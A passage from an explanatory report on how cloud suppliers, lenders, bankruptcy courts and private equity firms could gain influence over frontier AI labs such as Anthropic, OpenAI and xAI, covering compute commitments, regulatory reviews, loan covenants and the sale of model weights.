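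Broadcom's purchase at the IPO was less than a hundredth the size of Amazon's stake, but Anthropic owes Broadcom more than it owes Amazon. Either side can cancel the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so Anthropic can stop paying for the capacity but could also lose it within three months.

News reports on Anthropic's October filing gave very different totals for its commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) used $441 billion, while Mowshowitz put all the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

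The lowest and highest figures are compatible if the lowest covers only leases, which are rentals of particular machines or buildings, and the highest also includes purchase commitments, such as agreements to spend a minimum on cloud computing. The purchase commitments would then total about $383 billion, and the $278.5 billion in minimums owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft would make up nearly three-quarters of that. This split is an inference from the totals.

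Both figures are now out of date. In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in combined purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030.

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the first year, then an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, which is equivalent to about $67 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by roughly three-quarters just to match the later payments, which looks achievable because it rose by 45% in that quarter alone. The danger is that growth stops. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's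 customers can leave at any time, while its cloud commitments remain.

Outsiders can't easily trace all these relationships. In *Adding it Up* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 ties with suppliers, investors and hosts. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four of them. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus does not name Akamai.

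### Contract terms that steer a lab

The FTC's staff report is the most detailed official account of what these contracts contain. In January 2024 the commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to provide information about their three partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September 2024.

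Staff did not assess whether the partnerships were illegal or fully analyse competition. They also removed confidential details, so the report often attributes a term to "at least one" partnership without naming the companies. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented in part. Ferguson emphasised AI's promise for innovation and economic growth in the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

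A term in at least one lab's agreement with its cloud partner directly affected when the lab could release a model. The lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those it sold itself, so it could not attract customers by keeping a substantially better version on its own service. It also could not release a new model to its own customers as a trial before giving it to a much larger distributor. The term did not give the cloud company a veto over releases.

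Exclusive cloud agreements limited where a lab could buy computing. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies reaffirmed this in 2023. More than one partnership also restricted the lab's dealings with other cloud companies. Such terms matter most when a lab needs more computing than its partner can supply, because it then has to train less or ask permission to buy elsewhere.

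Consultation rights were weaker. At least one cloud company was entitled to advise its partner, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff found that companies used these rights to varying degrees. A supplier that hears of a decision early can object before the lab commits itself, and the objection may change the decision if the lab also needs a favour from the supplier.

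A lab's board can stop the lab from developing a technology, but it may be unable to stop a cloud partner that has rights to the lab's intellectual property. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology, such as models, training methods or source code, and some allowed it to sell products based on them. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and another described its partnership as a bridge until its own models were competitive. In November 2023, while OpenAI's leadership was in doubt, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

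Cloud companies also received information that an ordinary investor would rarely see. One could view its partner lab's weekly revenue trends and updates on the lab's customers. All three cloud companies also sell competing AI, so a lab may be showing a rival which of its products sell.

Minimum spending commitments were closely connected to investment. FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled them. One of the companies listed the chance to win a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership.

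Some newer deals tie payments to particular events. In early 2026, Amazon pledged $50 billion to OpenAI, about twice the combined publicly reported investment in the three partnerships the FTC studied. It was to pay $15 billion up front and the other $35 billion if OpenAI met certain conditions. Siegler reports that these may include an IPO and reaching AGI, though neither is confirmed.

If Amazon's $35 billion depended on an IPO, OpenAI would have a strong financial incentive to list its shares, whether or not a listing suited its mission. If the money depended on achieving AGI, OpenAI would have a motive to interpret the term generously. Its board could once threaten Microsoft with a declaration of AGI, but under this condition a declaration would also bring in cash from Amazon.

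Some of Anthropic's funding is also conditional. Google can set revenue targets, and Rijo found that milestones for computing capacity unlock funding from Amazon. Both kinds of target reward growth. A lab that held back a model for several months might miss a revenue target even if no investor had objected.

FTC staff highlighted that partnerships could affect competition by leaving less computing power and talent for other labs, making it harder to change cloud provider, and giving cloud companies sensitive information. The staff had some evidence for the first effect. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods.

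The deals also gave labs help from the cloud companies' engineers and discounts larger than some the companies advertised. A young lab that would spend most of its money on computing anyway may lose little by taking an investment in the form of computing.

### Material influence under UK law

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether Microsoft had gained a new level of control over OpenAI, because it can review a merger only if someone has gained a new level of control over a business. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, UK law recognises three levels. The lowest is material influence, which is the ability to influence a company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, or control in practice, and the highest is legal control. A company that moves up from one level to the next can trigger a review.

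The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after Altman's return. It formally opened an inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced the next day that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2025).

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and asked whether it had since gained de facto control. Silicon UK's *CMA Drops Microsoft’s OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus* quotes the authority as saying that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing. Because the level of control had not changed, the CMA had no power to review the partnership in its current form.

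The test is therefore poorly suited to a supplier that gains influence early and keeps it. Microsoft could invest billions more after 2019 without triggering a review, as long as its influence did not become control. The long wait for the CMA's decision also gave the companies time to loosen their ties.

A supplier with no votes could still have enough influence over a lab to trigger a CMA review. In a separate case, the CMA accepted that Microsoft did not have material influence over the French lab Mistral, but its decision also set out how it would assess AI partnerships. The law firm Weil notes that investigating these partnerships let the CMA consider whether contracts, rather than shares, could provide such influence.

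### Do technology companies already control the labs?

Siegler thinks large technology companies have avoided controlling stakes "only because that would actually raise red flags". On this view, a company that supplies a lab's computers, sells its models and owns much of its equity has little need for voting control, because it can get what it wants anyway.

OpenAI's history since 2023 suggests that Microsoft has had strong bargaining power over the company but not control. Microsoft began as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but in the 2025 restructuring it gave up even its right of first refusal, getting a very large cloud contract in return. Within months, Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud competitor, had agreed to invest in OpenAI. Microsoft would have had little reason to allow this if it controlled OpenAI.

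Anthropic relies on a wider range of suppliers. It buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, rents equipment from Broadcom and has a supply agreement with AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. Software written for one company's chips can take time to adapt to another's, but a lab that already uses several kinds can move work between them more easily. If Amazon threatened to withhold capacity, Google would have a strong reason to offer more.

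That protection depends on Google having capacity to spare. In late 2023, labs reported waiting months to rent AI chips, and in 2024 both Microsoft and Amazon said they had less capacity than customers wanted. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year even though SpaceX owns a competitor, which suggests that Anthropic could not easily get enough capacity elsewhere. While chips remain scarce, having several suppliers may protect a lab less than it would if those suppliers had spare capacity.

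The investors also compete with one another, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. This limits their loyalty to either lab, but also makes it harder for them to act together. Amazon, Google and Nvidia, for example, each want Anthropic to use their own chips rather than the others'.

Amazon also has more to lose from harming Anthropic than its current stake implies. Including notes it has not yet converted, Amazon has a claim on about 3.5 billion shares, worth about $289 billion at the IPO price.

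On the available evidence, no supplier can choose either lab's chief executive or order it to release a model. But competition among suppliers protects a lab only where their interests differ, and all of them earn more when the lab buys more computing. If Anthropic wanted to train fewer or smaller models for several years and Amazon objected, Anthropic could not count on Google for support, because Google would lose sales too.

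## Debt: what lenders can demand and what happens on default

Lenders don't get votes, and as long as a lab pays on time, they can do little except collect interest. When a lab breaks the terms of a loan, they can demand full repayment at once, and a lab that can't pay may have to give them a say over its spending. If it owes more than it is worth, its creditors can end up owning it.

Whether debt affects control of a model depends on who borrowed the money. xAI borrowed in its own name in 2025. SoftBank has borrowed tens of billions of dollars to buy shares in OpenAI, which owes none of that money. Separate companies have borrowed to buy chips and build data centres that labs rent.

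### How a broken promise gives lenders power

A loan agreement contains covenants, which are promises by the borrower. If the borrower breaks one, the lender gains rights stated in the agreement. A covenant might forbid the borrower to sell important assets or take on more debt without the lender's consent, or require it to hold a minimum amount of cash. The agreement may also give the lender collateral, which is property the lender can take and sell if the borrower defaults. An unsecured lender, one without collateral, has a right to repayment but no claim on any particular property.

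A borrower can default without missing a payment. Breaking a covenant, which is a promise in the loan agreement, is usually enough once any grace period has passed. The lender can then demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. Many agreements also contain a cross-default clause, which makes a default on one loan count as a default on another, so a lab that breaks a covenant on a small loan could have to repay its other loans immediately too.

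Lenders seldom want that, since a company in collapse repays less than one that recovers. They usually offer a waiver, which excuses the breach in return for a fee, higher interest, more collateral, limits on spending or the appointment of a restructuring officer. But under US law, a lender that effectively runs the borrower's business risks lawsuits from other creditors, and a court may rank its claim below theirs.

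If the talks fail, the lender can try to seize its collateral, and the borrower can stop it by filing for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which halts most attempts to collect debts. The existing managers normally stay in charge while the company negotiates a plan to pay its creditors, who vote on it in groups called classes. A class accepts the plan if the creditors in favour hold at least two-thirds of the debt voted and make up more than half of those voting. A court can impose the plan on a class of unsecured creditors that rejects it, but only if everyone ranking below that class gets nothing until it has been paid in full.

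### A default in numbers

Suppose a lab owes $4 billion on a loan secured by everything it owns, including its model weights. It also owes $3 billion to holders of unsecured notes and $1 billion to suppliers of computing power. Its preferred shareholders are entitled to $5 billion before the founders and staff, who hold common shares, receive anything.

The secured loan requires the lab to hold at least $2 billion in cash. An expensive training run leaves it with $1.8 billion. The lab has paid every bill, but the secured lenders can now demand repayment of $4 billion, and a cross-default clause lets the noteholders demand another $3 billion.

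The lenders agree to waive the breach for six months. The lab pays them a fee of 1%, or $40 million, and two percentage points more interest, or $80 million a year. It also promises not to spend more than $300 million a month on computing without their consent. Its next training run would cost $1 billion over two months, so the lenders can now veto it, which even a majority shareholder could not do directly.

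The lenders would use this veto to protect the lab's cash. They might stop a reckless training run because it was expensive, but they might also cut safety testing that brought in no revenue.

Six months later the lab runs out of money and files for bankruptcy. What each group receives depends on how much the business is worth after the costs of the case.

| Value of the lab | Secured lenders | Noteholders | Suppliers | Preferred shareholders | Founders and staff | Likely new owners |
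|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $3 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | Secured lenders |
| $6 billion | $4 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0 | $0 | Noteholders and suppliers |
| $10 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $0 | Preferred shareholders |

Ownership goes to the group whose claims the company's value covers only in part. If the business were worth $6 billion, the secured lenders could keep their $4 billion loan in place, since that value is enough to support it. The remaining $2 billion would become new shares, with 75% going to the noteholders and 25% to the suppliers. The founders would get nothing unless the business were worth more than $13 billion.

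Some funds buy troubled debt to become owners this way. If a fund bought all the notes at 40 cents on the dollar before the bankruptcy, it would pay $1.2 billion for three-quarters of the lab and the power to choose its board.

A lab would probably need to borrow more during the case to pay for computing and keep its staff. The new lender is usually repaid first and can set deadlines for a sale. If $1 billion of new lending added nothing to the lab's $6 billion value, the noteholders and suppliers would share $1 billion instead of $2 billion.

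The plan could also change the lab's charter. The US Bankruptcy Code requires a reorganised corporation to forbid non-voting shares in its charter and to distribute voting power appropriately among its share classes. Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares and its founders' Class F share would be hard to reconcile with those rules. The Code also requires directors to be chosen in a way consistent with public policy and with the interests of creditors and shareholders. Defenders of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could use that requirement to argue for keeping the trust. No court has considered such a case.

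### xAI's loans and the move into SpaceX

Among the frontier labs, xAI has come closest to this kind of exposure. Its oldest debt came from X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 with about $13 billion of borrowed money that X itself had to repay. The banks could not sell the debt to investors for years, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. In March 2025, xAI bought X for $33 billion in shares, which put the lab and the indebted social network in the same group.

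Three months later, Morgan Stanley began selling $5 billion of new debt for xAI, in two kinds of term loan and in senior secured notes, Fortune (2025) reported. The floating-rate part carried interest 7 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and the fixed-rate notes yielded about 12%. The bank said investors had ordered more than was on offer, Verdict reported, while The Next Web called demand modest by the standards of junk debt (debt with a high risk of default). Both could be true if orders exceeded the amount on offer only slightly.

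Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility* describes a secured loan to the operating company X.AI LLC that gave lenders a first-ranking claim on the collateral. The public summary doesn't list the assets, but loans of this type are often secured by nearly everything the borrower owns, including its intellectual property, so the collateral may have included the weights of xAI's Grok models. If so, lenders could have tried to force a sale of the weights after a default. They would have needed staff and computers to run the models, or a buyer that had both.

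xAI could not have carried this debt for long on its own earnings. In 2025 it had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) put the combined debt of X and xAI at about $17.5 billion. At an average rate of 10%, which is only a rough assumption, interest alone would have been $1.75 billion a year, or more than half of revenue. The lab needed new shareholders' money to pay its lenders.

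SpaceX removed the danger in March 2026, the month after it acquired xAI, by taking out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until longer-term financing is ready. The loan replaced five borrowings by X and xAI, according to Invezz's *Why SpaceX secured a $20B bridge loan ahead of its IPO* (2026). If SpaceX had not repaid the loan from other sources within six months of listing, the lenders could have required it to use the IPO proceeds, as Reuters' *SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026) reported. Repayment could have taken more than a quarter of what the IPO raised.

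After the listing, SpaceX sold $25 billion of notes due between 2031 and 2056, at interest rates of 5.35% to 6.65%, according to Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering*. The average rate, weighted by the size of each part, is about 5.9%, which comes to $1.46 billion in interest a year. At xAI's 12% rate, the interest would have been $3 billion a year.

Davis Polk calls these "senior notes" rather than "senior secured notes", which suggests that the holders have no collateral. They can seek repayment from all of SpaceX's assets, including its rockets and satellites, so trouble at xAI alone would not give them a claim on Grok. Musk's ten-vote shares would keep their voting power unless SpaceX itself became insolvent.

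### Anthropic's notes and Stability AI's unpaid bills

Amazon's convertible notes formally make it a creditor of Anthropic, but Mowshowitz considers them "already de facto converted". At the IPO price, the shares Amazon would get are worth about 25 times the notes' face value, so it has no reason to ask for cash. Amazon would benefit from being a creditor only if Anthropic's share price fell below the average conversion price, a drop of 96%. In a bankruptcy, it could then claim roughly the notes' $6.2 billion face value plus any unpaid interest.

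Broadcom could become a larger creditor if Anthropic pays much of its rent in notes. If Broadcom took back the equipment it rents to Anthropic, Anthropic would lose computing power, but Broadcom would not get the Claude models.

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, is an example of a lab that changed hands without going bankrupt. By early 2024 it was spending far more than it earned and was behind on payments to its computing suppliers. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive that March, though he wrote at the time that he still held a majority of the votes.

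In June 2024 a group that included Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, and the venture firms Greycroft, Coatue and Lightspeed invested a reported $80 million in Stability AI. Parker became executive chairman, and Prem Akkaraju, who had run a visual effects company, became chief executive. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of Stability's debts and released it from about $300 million of future commitments.

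The suppliers therefore gave up more than the new investors paid, and the investors chose the leadership. Mostaque had a majority, but that did not give Stability the money to pay its bills. The suppliers probably accepted because they would have done worse in a bankruptcy. Anyone could already download many of Stability's models, so a creditor that seized the weights would have had little to sell, and the staff could have left. Creditors would have far more reason to fight over a lab with secret weights and large revenue than over Stability, a small company with a mostly open product.

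### SoftBank's borrowing for OpenAI

SoftBank has spent $64.6 billion on a stake of about 13% in OpenAI. It sold all its Nvidia shares to help pay for the stake, and pledged more of its shares in the chip designer Arm and in its Japanese mobile business to borrow $9.1 billion, according to IFR's *SoftBank levers up to raise OpenAI stake as new US$100bn round nears* (2026).

In March 2026 five banks agreed to lend SoftBank up to $40 billion for a year without collateral, mainly for another investment in OpenAI (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). SoftBank drew $30 billion and arranged to repay the last $25.9 billion on 15 September, six months early (SoftBank Group, *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans*, 2026).

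SoftBank had meanwhile taken a two-year loan of $11.87 billion from about 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). It then sold $11.1 billion of bonds, the largest corporate junk-bond sale on record, as Gulf Times' *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026) reported. Including a further $10 billion loan linked to its OpenAI shares, it announced about $33 billion of new debt in August and September.

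SoftBank gained time, but at a high interest rate. One of the new bonds, due in 2034, carries 9.75% interest, the most SoftBank has ever paid, while Alphabet offered 5.2% in August on a bond due in 2033, according to Reuters' *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026). Even before these deals, the parent company's interest bill had roughly doubled in a year, to ¥265.8 billion (about $1.7 billion) for the three months to June, according to SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026).

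The $10 billion loan, secured by SoftBank's OpenAI stake, took four months to arrange. Banks could not agree on the value of shares in OpenAI, which is unlisted, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake*. SoftBank cut its request to $6 billion in May, then returned to $10 billion in July with a guarantee from the parent company. By contrast, SoftBank has said that lenders on its loans against Arm shares can take the shares but cannot pursue it for any shortfall, according to iTiger's *SoftBank Loads Up On Debt to Pay for OpenAI Bet*.

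Reports differ on what secures SoftBank's OpenAI loan. Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) reported in August that the collateral was the OpenAI stake itself. But according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, SoftBank has not formally pledged the shares, and the collateral is the borrower's cash account. If the value of the OpenAI shares named in the agreement falls far enough, SoftBank has to add cash or repay. Singh's account is probably right because it is later and more specific, though SoftBank's own phrase, a "loan using OpenAI shares", could support either.

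A loan secured by shares can force the borrower to find cash when it is hard to raise. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion against shares worth $25 billion, so that the loan is 40% of their value, and must bring that figure down if it exceeds 50%. If the shares lose 30% of their value, they are worth $17.5 billion and the loan is 57% of that. To get back to 40% by repaying debt, the company would need $3 billion just when its main asset has fallen in value and other lenders are nervous.

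Even if SoftBank defaulted and its lenders took all its OpenAI shares, the lenders would not control OpenAI's models, because the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint the directors. The lenders also have no claim on the model weights, because OpenAI is not the borrower.

The pressure on OpenAI would be indirect. SoftBank might be unable to join another funding round, or might sell its OpenAI shares cheaply and lower the price OpenAI could get for new ones. SoftBank would also benefit if OpenAI went public, because the shares would then have a market price and be easier to sell or borrow against. Yet in October Reuters reported that Sam Altman had ruled out going public in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. SoftBank's debts evidently did not determine OpenAI's timetable, at least while SoftBank could still refinance them.

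### How a bankrupt investor sold its Anthropic shares

When FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, its group held a stake in Anthropic that had cost around $500 million. Lawyers and restructuring specialists took over from Bankman-Fried, and their duty was to recover money for FTX's customers and other creditors.

In February 2024, a Delaware bankruptcy judge let FTX's bankruptcy estate sell its stake in Anthropic, then nearly 8% of the company. The estate sold about two-thirds of the stake the next month for $884 million and most of the rest by June, for a total of roughly $1.3 billion. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, which paid about $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street and funds run by Fidelity also bought shares.

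Anthropic ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds, CNBC reported that March. Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge a proposed buyer, so although Anthropic couldn't prevent the bankruptcy of a sympathetic investor, it had a say over who received the shares. It used that power selectively, accepting a state fund from a neighbouring country.

The shares carried no votes, so the sale did not affect who controlled Claude. For the estate, price and timing were what mainly mattered. Even if later share issues had diluted the stake by half, it would have been worth more than $40 billion at the price of Anthropic's IPO. FTX's managers had good reason to sell, because creditors were waiting and they had no mandate to bet on one AI company. But a bankrupt shareholder may have to sell well before a patient one would, and to whoever has cash at the time.

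### Chips and data centres in separate companies

Much AI infrastructure debt is owed by special-purpose vehicles, which borrow against the assets they hold. Meta used one for Hyperion, its data centre campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% and Meta 20%. The project was expected to cost about $27 billion, and a vehicle owned by the Blue Owl funds raised most of the money by selling bonds due in 2049.

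Meta rents the campus on four-year leases that can be extended. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to compensate the joint venture for a fall in the site's value, up to a limit. Investors therefore rely on Meta's ability to pay, even though Meta is not the borrower and can leave before the bonds fall due.

If the vehicle defaulted, its lenders could try to take over its interest in the buildings and the rent, but they would have no claim on Meta's models. They would want to keep the tenant, because an empty data centre earns no rent. US bankruptcy law generally lets a tenant of land or buildings stay for the rest of its lease when the landlord goes bankrupt, provided the tenant keeps paying.

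That protection doesn't cover rented equipment, so a chip lease is more precarious. In January 2026, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led $3.5 billion of financing for a vehicle run by Valor Equity Partners, an investor in xAI. The vehicle was to buy $5.4 billion of computing hardware, including Nvidia chips, and rent it to an xAI subsidiary. If a lab stops paying rent on such hardware, the owner can seek to take it back and rent it to someone else, though the lab's bankruptcy would delay this.

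If a lender repossesses a machine with model weights stored on it, people the lab didn't choose could get access to a copy, unless the lab has encrypted or erased it. The lender wouldn't own the weights just by recovering the machine. A careful lease would give the lab time to wipe the machines before handing them over.

Losing hardware can hurt a lab more than losing the copy of its weights stored on it, because a lab with its weights but too few chips cannot serve its customers or train a successor. The owner's threat to take the hardware back is strongest when chips are scarce, since the owner can quickly find another tenant. When chips are plentiful, the owner needs the lab at least as much as the lab needs the owner.

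OpenAI and SoftBank are also linked through property. Singh reports that SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed company, is expected to build and own an eight-gigawatt site in Ohio and rent it to OpenAI for 20 years. If OpenAI's business weakened, SoftBank could simultaneously face a fall in the value of its OpenAI shares, a demand for cash on its loan and doubts about whether OpenAI could pay its rent. OpenAI would then be negotiating with a landlord that was also a large shareholder and badly in need of money.

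### Could a bankruptcy court sell a model?

American law does not obviously prevent a lender from taking model weights as collateral. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted with small variations, covers most personal property, including intangibles such as trade secrets. The lender normally protects its claim by filing a public notice in the state where the borrower is incorporated.

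A lender that wants security over a registered copyright generally has to record its claim with the US Copyright Office, rather than with a state filing office. It is unclear whether a model's weights qualify for copyright, because American copyright protects human authorship and the weights are produced by an automated training process. A cautious lender would therefore file in both places. Trade secret law probably protects the lab better, but only while the weights stay secret. This makes the weights awkward to auction, since bidders will want to test the model but the seller can't let them take a copy.

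If a lab filed for bankruptcy, its lenders could not simply take the weights. The lab could keep using them while it prepared a plan, or ask the judge to approve a sale, which can take only weeks. The judge would consider whether the sale had a sound business reason and a fair process, and could transfer the weights free of most existing claims. Secured lenders can usually bid the debt they are owed in place of cash. In the earlier example, they could bid up to $4 billion for the weights without spending any cash, while a rival would have to outbid them in cash.

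Several things would limit what the buyer got:

- A company that already had a licence to the lab's technology could probably keep using it. The Bankruptcy Code protects licensees of patents, copyrights and trade secrets when the company that granted the licence goes bankrupt. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology run through 2032, so a buyer of OpenAI's models might have to share them with Microsoft.
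- The lab's own licences for software or data might not transfer without the consent of the companies that granted them.
- Staff could leave. Weights alone are worth much less without the people who know how to run and improve them, and they lose value quickly as newer models appear.

Governments could also limit who receives a lab's model weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but that May it said it would rescind the rule. Broader export controls and sanctions can still restrict transfers to particular countries and users, and a bankruptcy judge cannot waive them.

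Foreign buyers would face the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews purchases for national security risks. When the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, for example, the Chinese company Wanxiang won most of it at auction for about $257 million. CFIUS approved the purchase the next month, but A123's work for the US military went to an American buyer. A court could divide a frontier lab's contracts in the same way, but the weights would be harder to divide because the same model may serve both an army and the public.

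The judge would not necessarily consider safety. A bankruptcy sale is meant to raise money for creditors, and the highest bidder might have the weakest safeguards. But a bankrupt company must still obey laws that protect the public, and regulators can usually enforce them despite the halt on debt collection. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon contaminated property in violation of laws protecting public health. A government might argue by analogy that an insolvent lab cannot leave dangerous model weights on unguarded servers, but it would have to identify a law that the lab was breaking.

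No frontier lab has gone through bankruptcy, so no judge has had to value a lab's weights, decide who may inspect them or choose between a higher bid and a safer owner. Nobody knows whether a court would keep a safety board in place if creditors wanted to replace it. A lab could settle some of these questions in advance by refusing to pledge its weights or by requiring lenders to sell them only to buyers who meet stated security standards, though a bankruptcy court might not enforce every such promise.

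## Private equity: where buyout firms own parts of the AI business

Private equity firms borrow money to buy companies. None is known to control a frontier lab, but several own small stakes in labs, data centres that labs can rent, and parts of new companies that help businesses use the labs' models.

### How a leveraged buyout works

In a leveraged buyout, a private equity fund buys a company mostly with debt that the company itself takes on. The fund pays the rest with money from pension funds and other investors, who usually commit it for about ten years. After the purchase, the fund appoints a new board and often gives the managers shares that pay well if the company later sells at a good price. It normally plans to sell within three to seven years.

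Suppose a company makes $100 million a year in operating profit, and a fund buys it for ten times that, or $1 billion. The fund puts in $400 million. The company borrows the other $600 million at 9%, so it owes $54 million in interest in the first year. If the business grows, it repays $40 million of debt a year.

| | At purchase | Sale after five years of growth | Sale after a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
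| Operating profit | $100 million | $130 million | $70 million |
| Price at ten times profit | $1 billion | $1.3 billion | $700 million |
| Debt | $600 million | $400 million | $600 million |
| Left for the fund | $400 million | $900 million | $100 million |

Growth turns the fund's $400 million into $900 million, a return of 17.6% a year. If the fund had paid the whole $1 billion itself, it would have earned about 11.6% a year, ignoring tax. Debt magnifies losses too. In the last column, the price falls by 30% and the fund loses 75% of its money. The fund can't lose more than it put in, because the company owes the debt.

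A fund that bought an ordinary company with an AI lab inside it could choose the chief executive, order a model's release, cut the safety budget or sell the model's weights. Public benefit corporation status would hardly restrain the fund, because almost no other shareholders would be left to sue.

### Why buyouts don't suit frontier labs

The leading labs are far too expensive for buyout firms to acquire. OpenAI's valuation reached $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). The largest leveraged buyout on record as of 2025, an agreement that year to buy the video game publisher Electronic Arts for $55 billion, was less than a twentieth of that size. Blackstone, one of the biggest private equity firms, manages just over $1.3 trillion, including its property and credit funds, according to a July announcement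 by Hellman & Friedman (2026), a buyout firm that manages about $115 billion.

Buyout lenders also want steady profits to pay the interest. Anthropic was worth at least $1.1 trillion at its IPO price. With the same proportion of debt as in the example, it would owe $660 billion and pay about $59 billion a year in interest. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. It could free up cash by training fewer models, but then customers would probably leave for competitors with better ones.

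Even a fund with unlimited money would need permission to take over Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX. Under the share structure in Anthropic's October filing, the founders could outvote someone who bought every Class A share. OpenAI's nonprofit could also reject a buyer, as could Elon Musk at SpaceX.

### Small stakes and data centres

Public records show no frontier developer with a buyout firm as its majority owner. Anthropic and SpaceX name their large shareholders in their filings, and several other labs are units of listed technology companies. OpenAI has published less about its shareholders, but its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) says the $110 billion it announced in February came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The evidence is weakest for the private Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose ownership information dates from 2025.

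Some buyout firms hold minority stakes in frontier AI labs. News reports in August 2025 named Blackstone and TPG as new investors in OpenAI, and both joined Anthropic's $13 billion round the next month. That round valued Anthropic at $183 billion, so $1 billion would have bought about 0.5% of the company. A buyout firm with a stake that size has no more say over a model than a venture fund with the same stake.

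Buyout firms own whole data centre companies. Blackstone bought the American operator QTS in 2021 for about $10 billion, including debt, and led the purchase of AirTrunk, an Australian operator, in 2024. In October 2025 a group that included the AI Infrastructure Partnership and Global Infrastructure Partners, part of the asset manager BlackRock, agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Members of the AI Infrastructure Partnership include Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, so some of Aligned's likely customers and suppliers were on the buyers' side.

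Data centres suit buyouts much better than labs do. A long lease with a large technology company produces predictable rent, and lenders can value a building. The owner decides where to build, which tenants get space and what rent to ask when a lease ends. It has no say over what a tenant trains, and it can't normally evict a tenant that keeps to the lease. It gains leverage when a lab needs more space quickly.

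### The joint ventures with OpenAI and Anthropic

Private equity firms got closer to the labs in 2026 by helping to set up companies that install AI systems in other businesses. Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026) explained that the firms joined with the labs because AI threatened many of the companies they owned and they couldn't beat it. The labs wanted customers, and Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026) noted that buyout firms control many companies and influence what those companies spend on software.

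| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 11 May 2026 | 4 May 2026 |
| Main financial partners | TPG, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield | Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs |
| Money | More than $4 billion from investors, up to $1.5 billion from OpenAI | About $1.5 billion, including about $300 million from Anthropic |
| Who controls it | OpenAI | Not public |
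| Guaranteed return | 17.5% a year for five years | None reported |
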